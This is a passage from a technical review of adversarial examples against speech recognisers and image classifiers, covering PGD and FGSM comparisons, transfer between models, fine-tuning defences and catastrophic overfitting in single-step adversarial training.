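Masked gradients can distort the comparison too. Olivier and Raj (2022) ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD and Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on the same recognisers. Transformers were harder to attack than LSTMs under PGD, but easier under the targeted attack. The targeted attack succeeded on every recording for both Transformers, at 37 and 40 dB, but on only 91% and 66% of recordings for the two LSTMs, at 23 and 14 dB. If PGD measured a recogniser's true robustness, the two attacks should not give such different results.

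In the same experiments, models with a decoder that generates text piece by piece were harder to attack than models with CTC. Olivier and Raj suspect that these models are simply deeper and that their gradients are less useful to PGD, since the targeted attack still broke the Transformer version completely. Abdullah and colleagues explain that attacking a recurrent model means carrying the gradient back through all the time steps, and it can explode or vanish on the way. That may be why the LSTMs resisted the targeted attack, though it doesn't explain why PGD worked so well on them.

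Maximising the CTC loss, on which the recogniser was trained, can also be less effective than distorting the network's hidden layer. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues compared it with an attack that does not use the transcript and moves the values in the last hidden layer as far as possible from the originals. On WavLM at 20 dB, raising the CTC loss added 20 percentage points to the WER, while distorting the hidden layer added 47.

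A likely reason is that a high loss doesn't require many wrong words. If one alignment dominates, lowering the probability of a single character from nearly 1 to 10⁻¹⁰ adds about 23 to the loss and changes one word. Lowering the probabilities of ten characters in ten different words to 0.1 also adds about 23, but probably changes all ten words. An attacker following the loss gradient has no reason to prefer the second outcome. Houdini, the attack that Cisse and colleagues published in 2017, addressed this mismatch by using the task's performance measure, not just the training loss.

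WER is a coarse measure. It doesn't reflect changes in the scores that don't alter a word, and a transcript that is already nonsense can't get much worse. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the attack. Over 1,000 recordings at ε = 0.001, Prescott and colleagues give Whisper's average WER as 38.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±5.15 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 83 points between recordings. A few recordings must have had WERs far above 100%, probably because Whisper produced long stretches of text that nobody had spoken. For wav2vec 2.0, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 12 points.

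An empty transcript also has a high word error rate (WER). *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports a WER of 61% for PGD on Whisper-small, and 99.5% for Muting Whisper, an attack designed to make the model stop transcribing.

### Spectral features and raw waveforms

Carlini and Wagner attributed part of the nonlinearity to the MFCC computation, which includes a fixed logarithm. If that logarithm were the main obstacle to gradient attacks, a recogniser that has none and learns its features from the waveform should be easier to attack.

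Prescott and colleagues' results point the other way. From ε = 0.001 upwards, PGD did more damage to Whisper, which has a log-mel front end, than to wav2vec 2.0, which works on the raw waveform. At ε = 0.0001 it raised both WERs by less than two points, with a slightly larger rise for wav2vec 2.0. At ε = 0.02, Whisper's WER was 95.5% and wav2vec 2.0's was 34.1%. Uniform random noise within the same limit left both recognisers within 1.3 points of their clean error rates. HuBERT, which also works on the raw waveform, held up fairly well in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), where a network trained to generate perturbations raised HuBERT's WER from about 2% to at most 27%.

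But Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 also differ in almost every other way. When Whisper gets a token wrong, the mistake feeds into the tokens that follow, while a wrong frame in a CTC model such as wav2vec 2.0 usually damages only the words around it. The two attacks also maximised different losses, cross-entropy for Whisper and CTC for wav2vec 2.0.

The low figures for wav2vec 2.0 may also be partly due to weak attacks. In 2022, Olivier and Raj made perturbations at 25 dB on a version of the model fine-tuned on 100 hours of speech. When they applied these to the version fine-tuned on 960 hours, its WER was 84%. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues attacked a 960-hour version directly, using 300 steps and a limit of 20 dB, which allows louder perturbations. Two of their tables contradict each other about which of their two attacks worked better on wav2vec 2.0, possibly because the columns in one are swapped,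 but in either case the average WER did not exceed about 55%. Perturbations made on a different version of the model shouldn't do more damage than a direct attack that is allowed to be louder, unless the direct attack is far from the strongest possible.

Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack gives a cleaner comparison, because in Olivier and Raj's experiments it succeeded on every recording for both kinds of input. It fooled the Transformer with CTC, which takes filter-bank features, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB. The three wav2vec 2.0 models, which take the raw waveform, required louder perturbations, at 32 to 35 dB. Removing the fixed front end therefore didn't make the attack easier. However, an attack with thousands of steps can follow a curved loss, so these results show how easy the models are to fool and are only indirect evidence of how linear they are.

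The comparisons of FGSM with PGD are more informative, even though all the recognisers tested have a spectral front end, because the gap between the two attacks varied widely. FGSM's single step did about an eighth of PGD's damage on the Conformer and two-thirds or more on DeepSpeech 2, and on the Transformer, label smoothing determined which attack was stronger. The network and its training evidently matter at least as much as the features in determining how well a single gradient step works compared with many. These results also give little support to the LSTM half of Carlini and Wagner's explanation. Among the models for which PGD behaved as expected, the single step did best on a recurrent network and worst on the Conformer, which has no recurrence.

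Nobody seems to have published the most useful comparison, which is FGSM against PGD on a recogniser that works on the raw waveform. It would take Prescott and colleagues little extra work, because they already have the models, the recordings and the noise control. They would only have to replace their 100 steps of size ε/40 with one step of size ε from the unaltered recording. If the single step did a much larger share of the damage at ε = 0.001 on wav2vec 2.0 than on recognisers with spectral features, the front end would again be a plausible explanation.

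## Whether adversarial examples transfer between models

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear view to explain why images altered to fool one network often fool others. They supposed that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. Because learning algorithms generalise, that classifier has much the same weights whichever subset of the data it is trained on. If so, different networks should have similar input gradients, and a perturbation that follows one network's gradient should also raise the loss of the others.

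### How similar the gradients have to be

Call the model that the attacker can differentiate the proxy, and the model under attack the victim. Let g be the proxy's input gradient and h the victim's. If the attacker adds ε sign(g) to the input, the victim's loss rises by about

ε(h₁ sign(g₁) + h₂ sign(g₂) + … + hₙ sign(gₙ)).

Suppose that all entries of h have the same size and that a share p of its signs match those of g. The rise is then 2p − 1 times that of the best direct attack on the victim, or a fifth of it if 60% of the signs match. Random noise with the same limit typically achieves 1/√n of the direct attack's rise, which is 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 0.8% for a second of audio. A 60% match therefore makes a transferred perturbation much stronger than noise, though the attacker needs five times the ε of a direct attack to get the same rise.

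In the earlier 784-pixel example, the best perturbation lowered a score of 5 by 9.8. A transferred perturbation would change that label only if at least about 76% of its signs matched those of the best perturbation.

The formula assumes that h stays the same along the step, so the linear account of transfer requires the models to have similar gradients and the victim to be nearly linear over the step. If two perfectly linear models had unrelated weights, adversarial examples made for one would rarely fool the other, so a failure to transfer is not by itself evidence that either model is nonlinear.

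### The 2014 test

Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and an RBF network. They measured how often the shallow models chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network.

| Agreement with the maxout network's wrong class | Softmax | RBF |
|---|---|---|
| On all digits that the maxout network got wrong | 54.6% | 16.0% |
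| Only on digits that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

Dividing the upper figures by the lower ones shows that the two shallow models, softmax and the RBF network, misclassified about 65% and 29% of these digits. Under direct FGSM attacks, their error rates were 99.9% and 55.4%.

The linear model agreed with the maxout network much more often than the RBF network did, as the hypothesis predicts. Two models that picked at random from the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. The true baseline is probably higher, because models predict some digits more often than others. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to a maxout network, 45.3% of its confident answers were "5" and none were "8". If one digit made up 45% of both models' wrong answers and the rest were spread evenly, the models would agree about 24% of the time by chance. Some digits also look alike, so almost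 any classifier is more likely to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9 than for a 0. The linear model's 84.6% agreement with the maxout network is well above these baselines, but we can't tell how much of it comes from similar weights.

The RBF result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. An RBF network is far from linear, yet it agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of their shared mistakes and with the softmax classifier in 53.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network's behaviour has a strong linear component. This inference makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because agreement then supports it whether or not the second model is linear. All three models may instead rely on the same fragile patterns in the digits, the non-robust features discussed earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour explains a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.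 They compared the models' predicted labels, but comparing the signs of the gradients would have tested the hypothesis more directly.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested transfer between twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations designed to fool one network caused the average of all twelve to misclassify 87.9% of digits, compared with 91.1% for perturbations designed to fool the whole group. Each network contributes only a twelfth of the average, so most of the other eleven must have been fooled too.

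### One perturbation for many inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. If so, a perturbation should carry over between inputs as well as between models. The pattern that fooled the logistic regression on 3s and 7s carried over almost perfectly.

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every input. Neekhara and colleagues worked on these for speech in 2019, and *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* lists their method as an untargeted white-box attack on DeepSpeech.

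To test whether direction matters more than position, an attacker has to try the pattern on recordings that were not used to find it. Suppose 100 recordings have input gradients of equal length that are all perpendicular to one another. The rescaled sum of these gradients is a pattern that raises the loss on each recording by a tenth as much as that recording's own gradient would. It has no effect on a new recording whose gradient is perpendicular to all of these. Success on new recordings would therefore mean that the gradients have a component in common. This test is demanding for speech because words occur at different times, so the pattern coincides with different sounds in every clip.

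Even then, the recogniser may not be nearly linear. A pattern that resembles speech could add stray letters in any pause, even if the loss is highly curved. Measuring how the scores in each frame change as the pattern gets louder would help distinguish the two explanations. *TransferBreaker* notes that universal attacks do less damage to each recording than attacks made for that recording, as we would expect if gradients agree only in part.

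### Speech recognisers trained from scratch

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found in their *SoK* survey that targeted examples almost never transfer between speech recognisers, even when the recognisers share their architecture, training data, settings and random seed. In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) tried to find out why. They began with DeepSpeech, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whichever component they removed, so they switched to a recogniser with only about 250,000 weights, trained on one-second recordings of the spoken digits one to nine.

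This small recogniser computes MFCCs, passes them through a simple recurrent layer and outputs a character for each frame. The researchers trained five copies with identical settings. They attacked recordings that all five transcribed correctly, using up to 500 gradient steps and aiming for each of the other eight digits in turn. An example counted as transferred if another copy output the same chosen digit. They then changed one thing at a time and trained five new copies:

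| Change | Transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of digits instead of recordings | 19% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label per clip instead of a character per frame | 99% |
| 30 words to choose from instead of 9 | 19% |
| Four words per recording instead of one | 4% |

MFCCs and recurrence, which Carlini and Wagner said made DeepSpeech nonlinear, both reduced transfer. But the version with one label per clip kept both and still had a 99% transfer rate, so they seem to hinder transfer mainly when the attacker has to control a sequence. The one-label version is the closest existing experiment to the single-label test suggested earlier, though it used many gradient steps and did not measure how far a single gradient remains accurate.

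Transfer becomes rarer in longer recordings at about the rate expected if each word transferred independently. If each word transferred 42% of the time, all four words of a phrase would transfer 0.42⁴, or 3%, of the time, close to the 4% that Abdullah and colleagues measured. For a sentence of 15 words, which they give as the average length in English, the chance would be about 1 in 450,000. A transfer rate of 0% between full-sized recognisers is therefore compatible with fairly similar gradients.

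The study has some weaknesses as a test of individual components. Its attack penalised large perturbations but did not limit their size, so changing a component may have raised the transfer rate partly by making the perturbations louder. With 30 words, the copies also agreed less often on ordinary recordings (87%, down from 92%). The image result is weak evidence about ordinary image classifiers, because the researchers flattened each picture into a row of 16,384 numbers and computed MFCCs from it. They report a transfer rate of 100% for ordinary image models.

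Another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), had explained the failure in *SoK* differently. It argued that the perturbations probably fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that this might matter more than differences between models. Its example was CommanderSong, an attack that used a model of random noise to make its perturbations more robust, and whose perturbations transferred from the open-source recogniser Kaldi to iFlytek's recogniser. However, CommanderSong embeds its commands in music, so its success doesn't show that quiet perturbations would transfer.

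Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found evidence that overfitting to the proxy does hurt transfer. They attacked a proxy with dropout on, so random parts of the network were disabled at each step. When they turned dropout off, the attack reached a low loss on the proxy much sooner, but the loss on other models became much higher. Yet preventing overfitting was not enough to make a chosen sentence transfer. Between two wav2vec 2.0 models they trained from scratch, the attack with dropout had a word-level success rate of 0% in both directions.

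Attacks with a less ambitious goal did sometimes transfer. Olivier and colleagues trained five small Conformers with the CTC loss, identical except for their random seeds, and tried only to add the word "But" to the start of each transcript. The attack worked on the proxy at least 96% of the time. It transferred in 18% of cases on average, and in 11% to 28% for individual pairs of models. Independently trained recognisers thus share some vulnerable directions, but too few to produce a whole sentence.

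The same researchers tested whether transfer between image classifiers falls as the attack's goal becomes more precise. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and tested the resulting images on another. The attack first had to make a chosen label rank first, then make chosen labels rank first and second, and so on. As they specified more ranks, the transfer rate fell from above 30% to near 10%, the level expected by chance, while the success rate on the attacked network stayed above 95%. Attacks with precise goals are therefore hard to transfer between image classifiers too.

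### Separately pretrained recognisers

Self-supervised models such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn to predict hidden parts of recordings before they learn to transcribe. Two such models may be fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights or from weights that were pretrained separately.

Olivier and colleagues tested both situations, along with models that had no pretraining. Every result in the table below uses the same proxy, a wav2vec 2.0 Base model pretrained and then fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Success is 100% minus the error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, with a minimum of zero. Two unrelated sentences score about 15–20% when errors are counted by character.

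| Victim | Relation to the proxy | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy itself | – | 96% | 85% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 100 hours | Same pretrained weights | 81% | 54% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 1 hour | Same pretrained weights | 69% | 34% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Separate pretraining, same recordings | 45% | 11% |
| Data2Vec Base | Separate pretraining with another method, same recordings | 38% | 0% |
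| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Separate pretraining on 60,000 hours | 29% | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | No pretraining | 8% | 0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | No pretraining | 8% | 0% |

Architecture cannot explain the difference, because the models without pretraining have the same design as some of the others. But they were less accurate, with WERs of 9% and 11% on clean recordings. To check whether lower accuracy protected them, Olivier and colleagues included a pretrained model that was fine-tuned on only 10 hours of transcribed speech and also had a WER of 11%. Perturbations made on separately pretrained wav2vec 2.0 models still achieved a character-level success rate of about 43% on it. The comparison also limits how much the 2022 list of components can explain, because all these models lack MFCCs and recurrence, yet the attacks produced no target words in the transcripts from the models trained from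 scratch.

Adversarial examples can transfer strongly between models that don't share weights. With HuBERT Large as the proxy, the word-level success rate was 55% on a larger HuBERT and 39% on a wav2vec 2.0 model, both pretrained separately on the same 60,000 hours of audio.

The strongest attack in the paper combined the losses of wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, ran for 10,000 steps and used a third model to select which perturbation to keep. At an SNR of 30 dB, its word-level success rate was 50–81% on six other models pretrained on the same or similar recordings. The rate was about 20% on two models pretrained on different collections and 6–8% on four models without self-supervised pretraining. The 6–8% rate was probably due to words that matched by chance, since it fell to 1–4% when the researchers made the perturbations louder. As an untargeted attack, the same perturbations raised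 the WER to at least 100% on all eight pretrained models and to 63–91% on the other four.

These rates give credit for partly correct sentences, so they are not comparable with Carlini and Wagner's. Language models also raised them by 8 to 17 percentage points. The attacker's targets were ordinary English sentences, so a decoder that corrects unlikely words moved the transcript closer to the target.

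Olivier and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap in the features that the models learn. Transcription requires only some of the information in speech, and people can follow a recording with most of its frequencies filtered out. Two recognisers trained from scratch can therefore learn different features and be equally accurate. A model that has to predict missing parts of the recording needs nearly all the features, so separately pretrained models should have more in common. A perturbation with a more precise goal depends on more features, so the two models must share more of them for it to transfer.

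This is plausible, and it could explain similar gradients without assuming that all networks approach one linear classifier. But the researchers did not measure the overlap, and their claim that pretraining is necessary for transfer is too broad. The claim fits the results for whole sentences at a low noise level, but not their own one-word attack on Conformers or the untargeted damage to recognisers without pretraining.

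### Fine-tuned copies of a public model

A company can download a public speech recogniser, fine-tune it on its own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* (October 2026) examines how much this secrecy protects the company against an attacker who has the public model but cannot query the fine-tuned one. The attack is untargeted and takes 50 gradient steps on the public model, with momentum and a step size that shrinks when progress stalls. The signal-to-noise ratio is at least 27 dB, so the perturbation has at most about 1/500 of the speech's power.

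*TransferBreaker* tested four public models: Whisper Medium, Whisper Large V3 Turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS-1B, which also uses CTC. Each was fine-tuned on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. On average, the perturbations raised WER from 24.5% to 136% on the public models and from 16.4% to 92.6% on the fine-tuned ones, so they were less effective after transfer. The paper describes the transferred attack as nearly as strong as a white-box one, but it doesn't report a direct attack on an ordinarily fine-tuned model, which would be needed to establish this.

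Fine-tuning Whisper Medium and wav2vec 2.0 on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech lowered the word error rate under attack by only 4 to 5 points from its level at 30 hours, leaving it at around 82%.

Whisper and the CTC models failed differently. Whisper's mistakes affect the text it produces next, so a corrupted recording can make it repeat itself in a loop or produce fluent but unrelated text. One Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. A reader couldn't tell from such a transcript that it was wrong. The CTC models' errors stayed local, and the number of frames limits how much text they can produce.

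*TransferBreaker* describes the errors of CTC models as mostly substitutions and deletions, but this does not fit every case. CTC models can also break one word into several, as when the three Polish words "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte", with three substitutions and two insertions giving a WER of at least 167%. The public MMS-1B reached 171% on Portuguese, which is possible only if at least two-fifths of its errors were insertions. The difference between the two designs also makes WER a poor way to compare how well perturbations transfer to them.

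The defence in *TransferBreaker* changes fine-tuning in three ways. It trains the private model on perturbations made against the frozen public model. It penalises the distance between the private model's internal representation of an altered recording and the public model's representation of the clean one. It also trains on perturbations that combine the gradients of both models, to protect against attackers who build a better proxy. Together these changes lowered the average WER under the transferred attack to 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. The WER on clean recordings rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. Seven other attacks, including some designed to improve transfer, raised the WER of the defended models by at most 3.6 points more than the researchers' own attack.

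The 27.8% applies only to an attacker who uses the public model as the proxy. The results for Polish show how much better an attacker can do with a closer proxy:

| Perturbations made on | Whisper Medium, WER | wav2vec 2.0, WER |
|---|---|---|
| The public model | 24.2% | 24.8% |
| A copy with the same defence, trained on other recordings | 44.1% | 40.7% |
| A copy with the same defence and recordings, but another random seed | 48.6% | 45.2% |
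| The defended model itself | 57.5% | 54.5% |

The defended models are still fragile, but many of their fragile directions no longer match the public model's. Even a different random seed makes the attack about 9 points less effective, although both copies started from the same weights and were trained on the same recordings.

### Whether first-order effects explain this transfer

The theory in *TransferBreaker* uses the formula from the start of this section, with the public model as the proxy and the private model as the victim. Training the private model on perturbations from the public model should reduce the rise in loss that the formula predicts. Standard adversarial fine-tuning has the harder goal of reducing the private model's sensitivity in every direction.

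Some of the results fit this account. On Polish, a Whisper Medium model trained only on the public model's perturbations had a WER of 22.4% under the transferred attack, compared with 44.0% for one given standard adversarial fine-tuning. Under direct attack, the first model did worse, with a WER of 65.8% compared with 57.0%. But training against a particular attack would probably help most against that attack even if the loss were strongly curved.

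The theory assumes that first-order effects dominate at 27 dB. The argument for this, in an appendix, relies on the limit on the perturbation's power and on work by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues. It does not include measurements of the effect of curvature in any of the recognisers. Simon-Gabriel's group studied image classifiers, in some experiments with perturbations of about a fifth of a grey level. Comparisons of single-step and iterative attacks on speech recognisers give the assumption less support. On the Conformer, at a limit of roughly 35 dB, a single-step attack added only 13% as many errors as a seven-step attack. A limit of 27 dB allows about 2.5 times that amplitude. DeepSpeech 2 behaved more linearly. Nobody has published this comparison for the four models in *TransferBreaker*.

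Attacks can transfer well between a public model and its fine-tuned copies even if none of these models is nearly linear. Fine-tuning starts from the same weights and may change them only slightly, so the copies can keep the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. An attack that follows a curved path on the public model could therefore also work on the copies. Repeating the experiment with a single gradient step, and measuring how closely the two models' gradients agree before and after that step, would show how much of the transfer the first-order theory explains.

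## Training on single-step adversarial examples

The defences against transferred attacks train a model on adversarial examples, an idea nearly as old as the examples themselves. It was impractical with the slow L-BFGS search of 2013, but with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples for every training batch. They minimised a mixture of two losses:

α J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) J(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

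The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM copy. α is 0.5 throughout. Each update changes the weights, so the next batch's perturbations are computed with the new weights.

### When one step is enough

Adversarial training is meant to lower the worst loss that an attacker can cause:

minimise over θ the average of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An FGSM example is only one of the allowed inputs, so its loss is a lower bound on the maximum loss over those inputs. Lowering this bound does not necessarily lower the maximum. Training on FGSM examples is therefore sound only while the single step comes close to the worst case, which it does if the signs of the input gradient stay the same over the whole allowed range.

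For logistic regression they always do, and the maximum has an exact formula:

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b)))

In the earlier digit example, the clean score was 5 and the attack lowered it by 9.8, so this loss uses a score of −4.8. To reduce the loss, training has to raise the clean score or shrink the weights. The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which adds the sum of absolute weights to the loss as a penalty, but here the sum is inside the logarithm. Once the clean score is well above the 9.8 that the attack subtracts, the loss is almost zero and the penalty on the weights disappears, while ordinary weight decay continues to penalize them. On a maxout network, a weight-decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%, whereas adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

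Adversarial training can help a deep network more than a linear model. Unlike a linear model, a deep network can keep its output nearly constant around every training image and still give different images different labels. But for a deep network, the single step only approximates the worst-case perturbation.

### The 2014 results on MNIST

Adversarial training lowered the maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%. Five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%, with four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. That average was the best published result for models that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, though it was not statistically better than another model's 0.79%.

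Adversarial training cut the error on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped. A network trained on digits with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, and one trained on uniform noise misclassified 90.4%. This follows from the linear argument, since random noise rarely points near the damaging direction.

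The 17.9% error rate shows resistance only to FGSM, because the paper includes no iterative attack. FGSM examples made on the original network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than examples made on the trained network itself. An attack that uses a network's own gradient should normally do more damage than one made on another network, so the single step may have missed more damaging perturbations.

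On MNIST, networks trained on single-step examples can resist stronger attacks if the step starts from a random point within the allowed range, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free*. At ε = 0.3, their network classified 88.8% of digits correctly under PGD, compared with 89.9% for a network trained on PGD examples. An older variant with a more restricted random start averaged 35% over ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points, so some runs must have worked while others failed almost completely.

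### A collapse within one epoch

The attraction of single-step training is its cost. An epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as long as two ordinary epochs, while training on PGD examples multiplies the cost by roughly the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 grey levels, Wong and colleagues compared several versions. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

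| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, step of 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The networks with 0% became fairly robust during training, then lost all that robustness within an epoch or two. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, but here the network has overfitted to the single-step attack used in training, and its accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images.

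Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse on a similar network. Around epoch 23, its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM. Testing only with FGSM would have made the defence appear to have improved sharply.

They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within ε of it. It is 1 if the loss is linear over that range and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so the single step approximated the stronger attack well.

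### How the network escapes the single step

Suppose that changing one pixel by d grey levels adds d(8 − d)/4 to the loss, and that ε is 8. The slope at d = 0 is 2, so FGSM moves the pixel up by 8, where the added loss is zero. PGD with small steps stops at d = 4, where the added loss is 4. Training on the FGSM example minimizes the loss only at d = 8 and does not reduce the higher loss between 0 and 8.

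Gradient descent doesn't prevent such humps. The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, so the weight update treats the perturbation as fixed. As Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014, the update can't account for how the attacker will react to the new weights. They tried perturbations that vary smoothly with the gradient, which avoid this problem, but these improved clean accuracy much less.

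Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a case simple enough to show where the curvature comes from. They trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters on FGSM examples at ε = 10 grey levels, and it collapsed in the same way. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. On a clean image, most of this filter's ReLUs were off, so they contributed nothing to the input gradient. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, and the gradient changed completely. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to individual filters, so the same mechanism may not explain every collapse.

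The two papers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suspected that it adds needed variety to the training examples. Without it, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε up or down, so the network might learn to resist only changes of that size. They observed that PGD's changes on collapsed networks tended to be between zero and ε in size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running PGD during training and then pushing every pixel's change to the full ε. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, as good as the 50.5% from ordinary PGD training, so training on changes smaller than ε is not necessary.

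Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. If a pixel starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves up by 1.25ε and is clipped at ε, it reaches the limit in only 62.5% of cases. At ε = 8, this makes the whole perturbation about as long as an FGSM step of 7, and the tangent plane is more accurate over shorter distances. With training stopped at the best moment in both cases, FGSM with a step of 7 and no randomness gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, against 45.6% for the random start. This is strong evidence for their explanation, which also accounts for the failure of the random start with a step of 16 in the table above.

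A shorter step delays the collapse but does not prevent it. In one set of experiments, a random start extended the usable range of ε from 6 to 9 grey levels, but at 10 the accuracy under PGD was again 0%. Longer training also brings the collapse back. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), networks trained for 200 epochs at ε = 8 ended at 0.00% accuracy with or without the random start. N-FGSM, a variant with more noise, reached 36.8%, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that it also collapses at larger ε.

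On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse with perturbations of 2 or 4 grey levels. This fits the results of attacks on Inception v3, where single-step attacks were nearly as effective as multi-step attacks at 2 grey levels but far less effective at 16.

Catastrophic overfitting complicates the 2014 idea that more nonlinear models might resist attack. Training against a linear attack produced a more nonlinear network, which resisted that attack almost perfectly but had no resistance to PGD.

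### Penalising curvature

If the single step fails because the loss curves, a developer can penalise the curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32 grey levels and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But reducing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which made training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone.

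Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoid that extra differentiation. Their method, ELLE, penalises the local linearity error described earlier for ImageNet networks. It computes this error from only three values of the loss, taken at two random perturbations of an image and at a mix of the two.

For a smooth loss, the error before squaring is approximately α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along the line between the two perturbed images, where α is the mixing weight. The penalty can therefore detect curvature that FGSM misses. One example is the earlier pixel, where a change of d adds 50d² to the loss. The added loss is 0.5 at d = −0.1 and d = 0.1 but 0 halfway between them, so the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25.

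A constant penalty is probably stronger than necessary, since the error was small in the early epochs, before FGSM training collapsed. A second version, ELLE-A, starts without a penalty. It applies the full penalty when the error rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far, and the penalty then decays.

The results below are for CIFAR-10, with accuracy under AutoAttack first and clean accuracy second:

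| Training | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM + GradAlign | 44.7% / 80.5% | 17.5% / 44.4% |
| FGSM + ELLE | 42.8% / 80.1% | 18.3% / 59.7% |
| FGSM + ELLE-A | 44.3% / 79.8% | 18.0% / 59.2% |
| Ten steps of PGD | 47.0% / 79.1% | 24.8% / 59.6% |

Plain FGSM training scored 0% under AutoAttack. Both versions of ELLE prevented this collapse and took less than half as long as earlier methods that enforce linearity. With perturbations of 16 grey levels, however, training on PGD examples still scored more than 6 points higher than ELLE.

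Experiments on a simple network in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) suggest that keeping the loss nearly linear might be enough to prevent a collapse but is not necessary.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

Another approach is to allow some curvature and adjust the attack to it. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) first tested a collapsed network, trained at ε = 8, with FGSM at many step sizes. Its accuracy was high at a step of 6 but dropped sharply at a step of 2, a pattern much like that of the pixel with a hump in its loss. They call this epsilon overfitting.

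SORA compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step. If g is the input gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it, the ratio of the two slopes is

v = sign(g)·g′ / (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|),

and the next step size is α₀/(1 − v), up to a maximum of 2ε. For an exactly linear loss v is 1, and SORA takes the maximum step. For the pixel with the hump, the slope falls from 2 to 1 after a trial step of α₀ = 2, so v = 0.5 and the new step is 2/0.5 = 4, exactly at the peak.

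SORA's calculated step is approximate because real losses are not exact parabolas and because SORA takes shortcuts to avoid extra computation. Training already computes g to make the adversarial example, and it can obtain g′ during the weight update by carrying backpropagation one layer further, to the input. Since g′ is available only after the step has been taken, SORA sets the step for each batch from a running average of v over previous batches. It also gives each pixel value its own random step between zero and the calculated size. With the published settings at ε = 8, the calculated step drops below the maximum only when the slope has fallen by more than about 32%.

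The cosine between g and g′ also gives an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3775, but the accuracies under FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3825.

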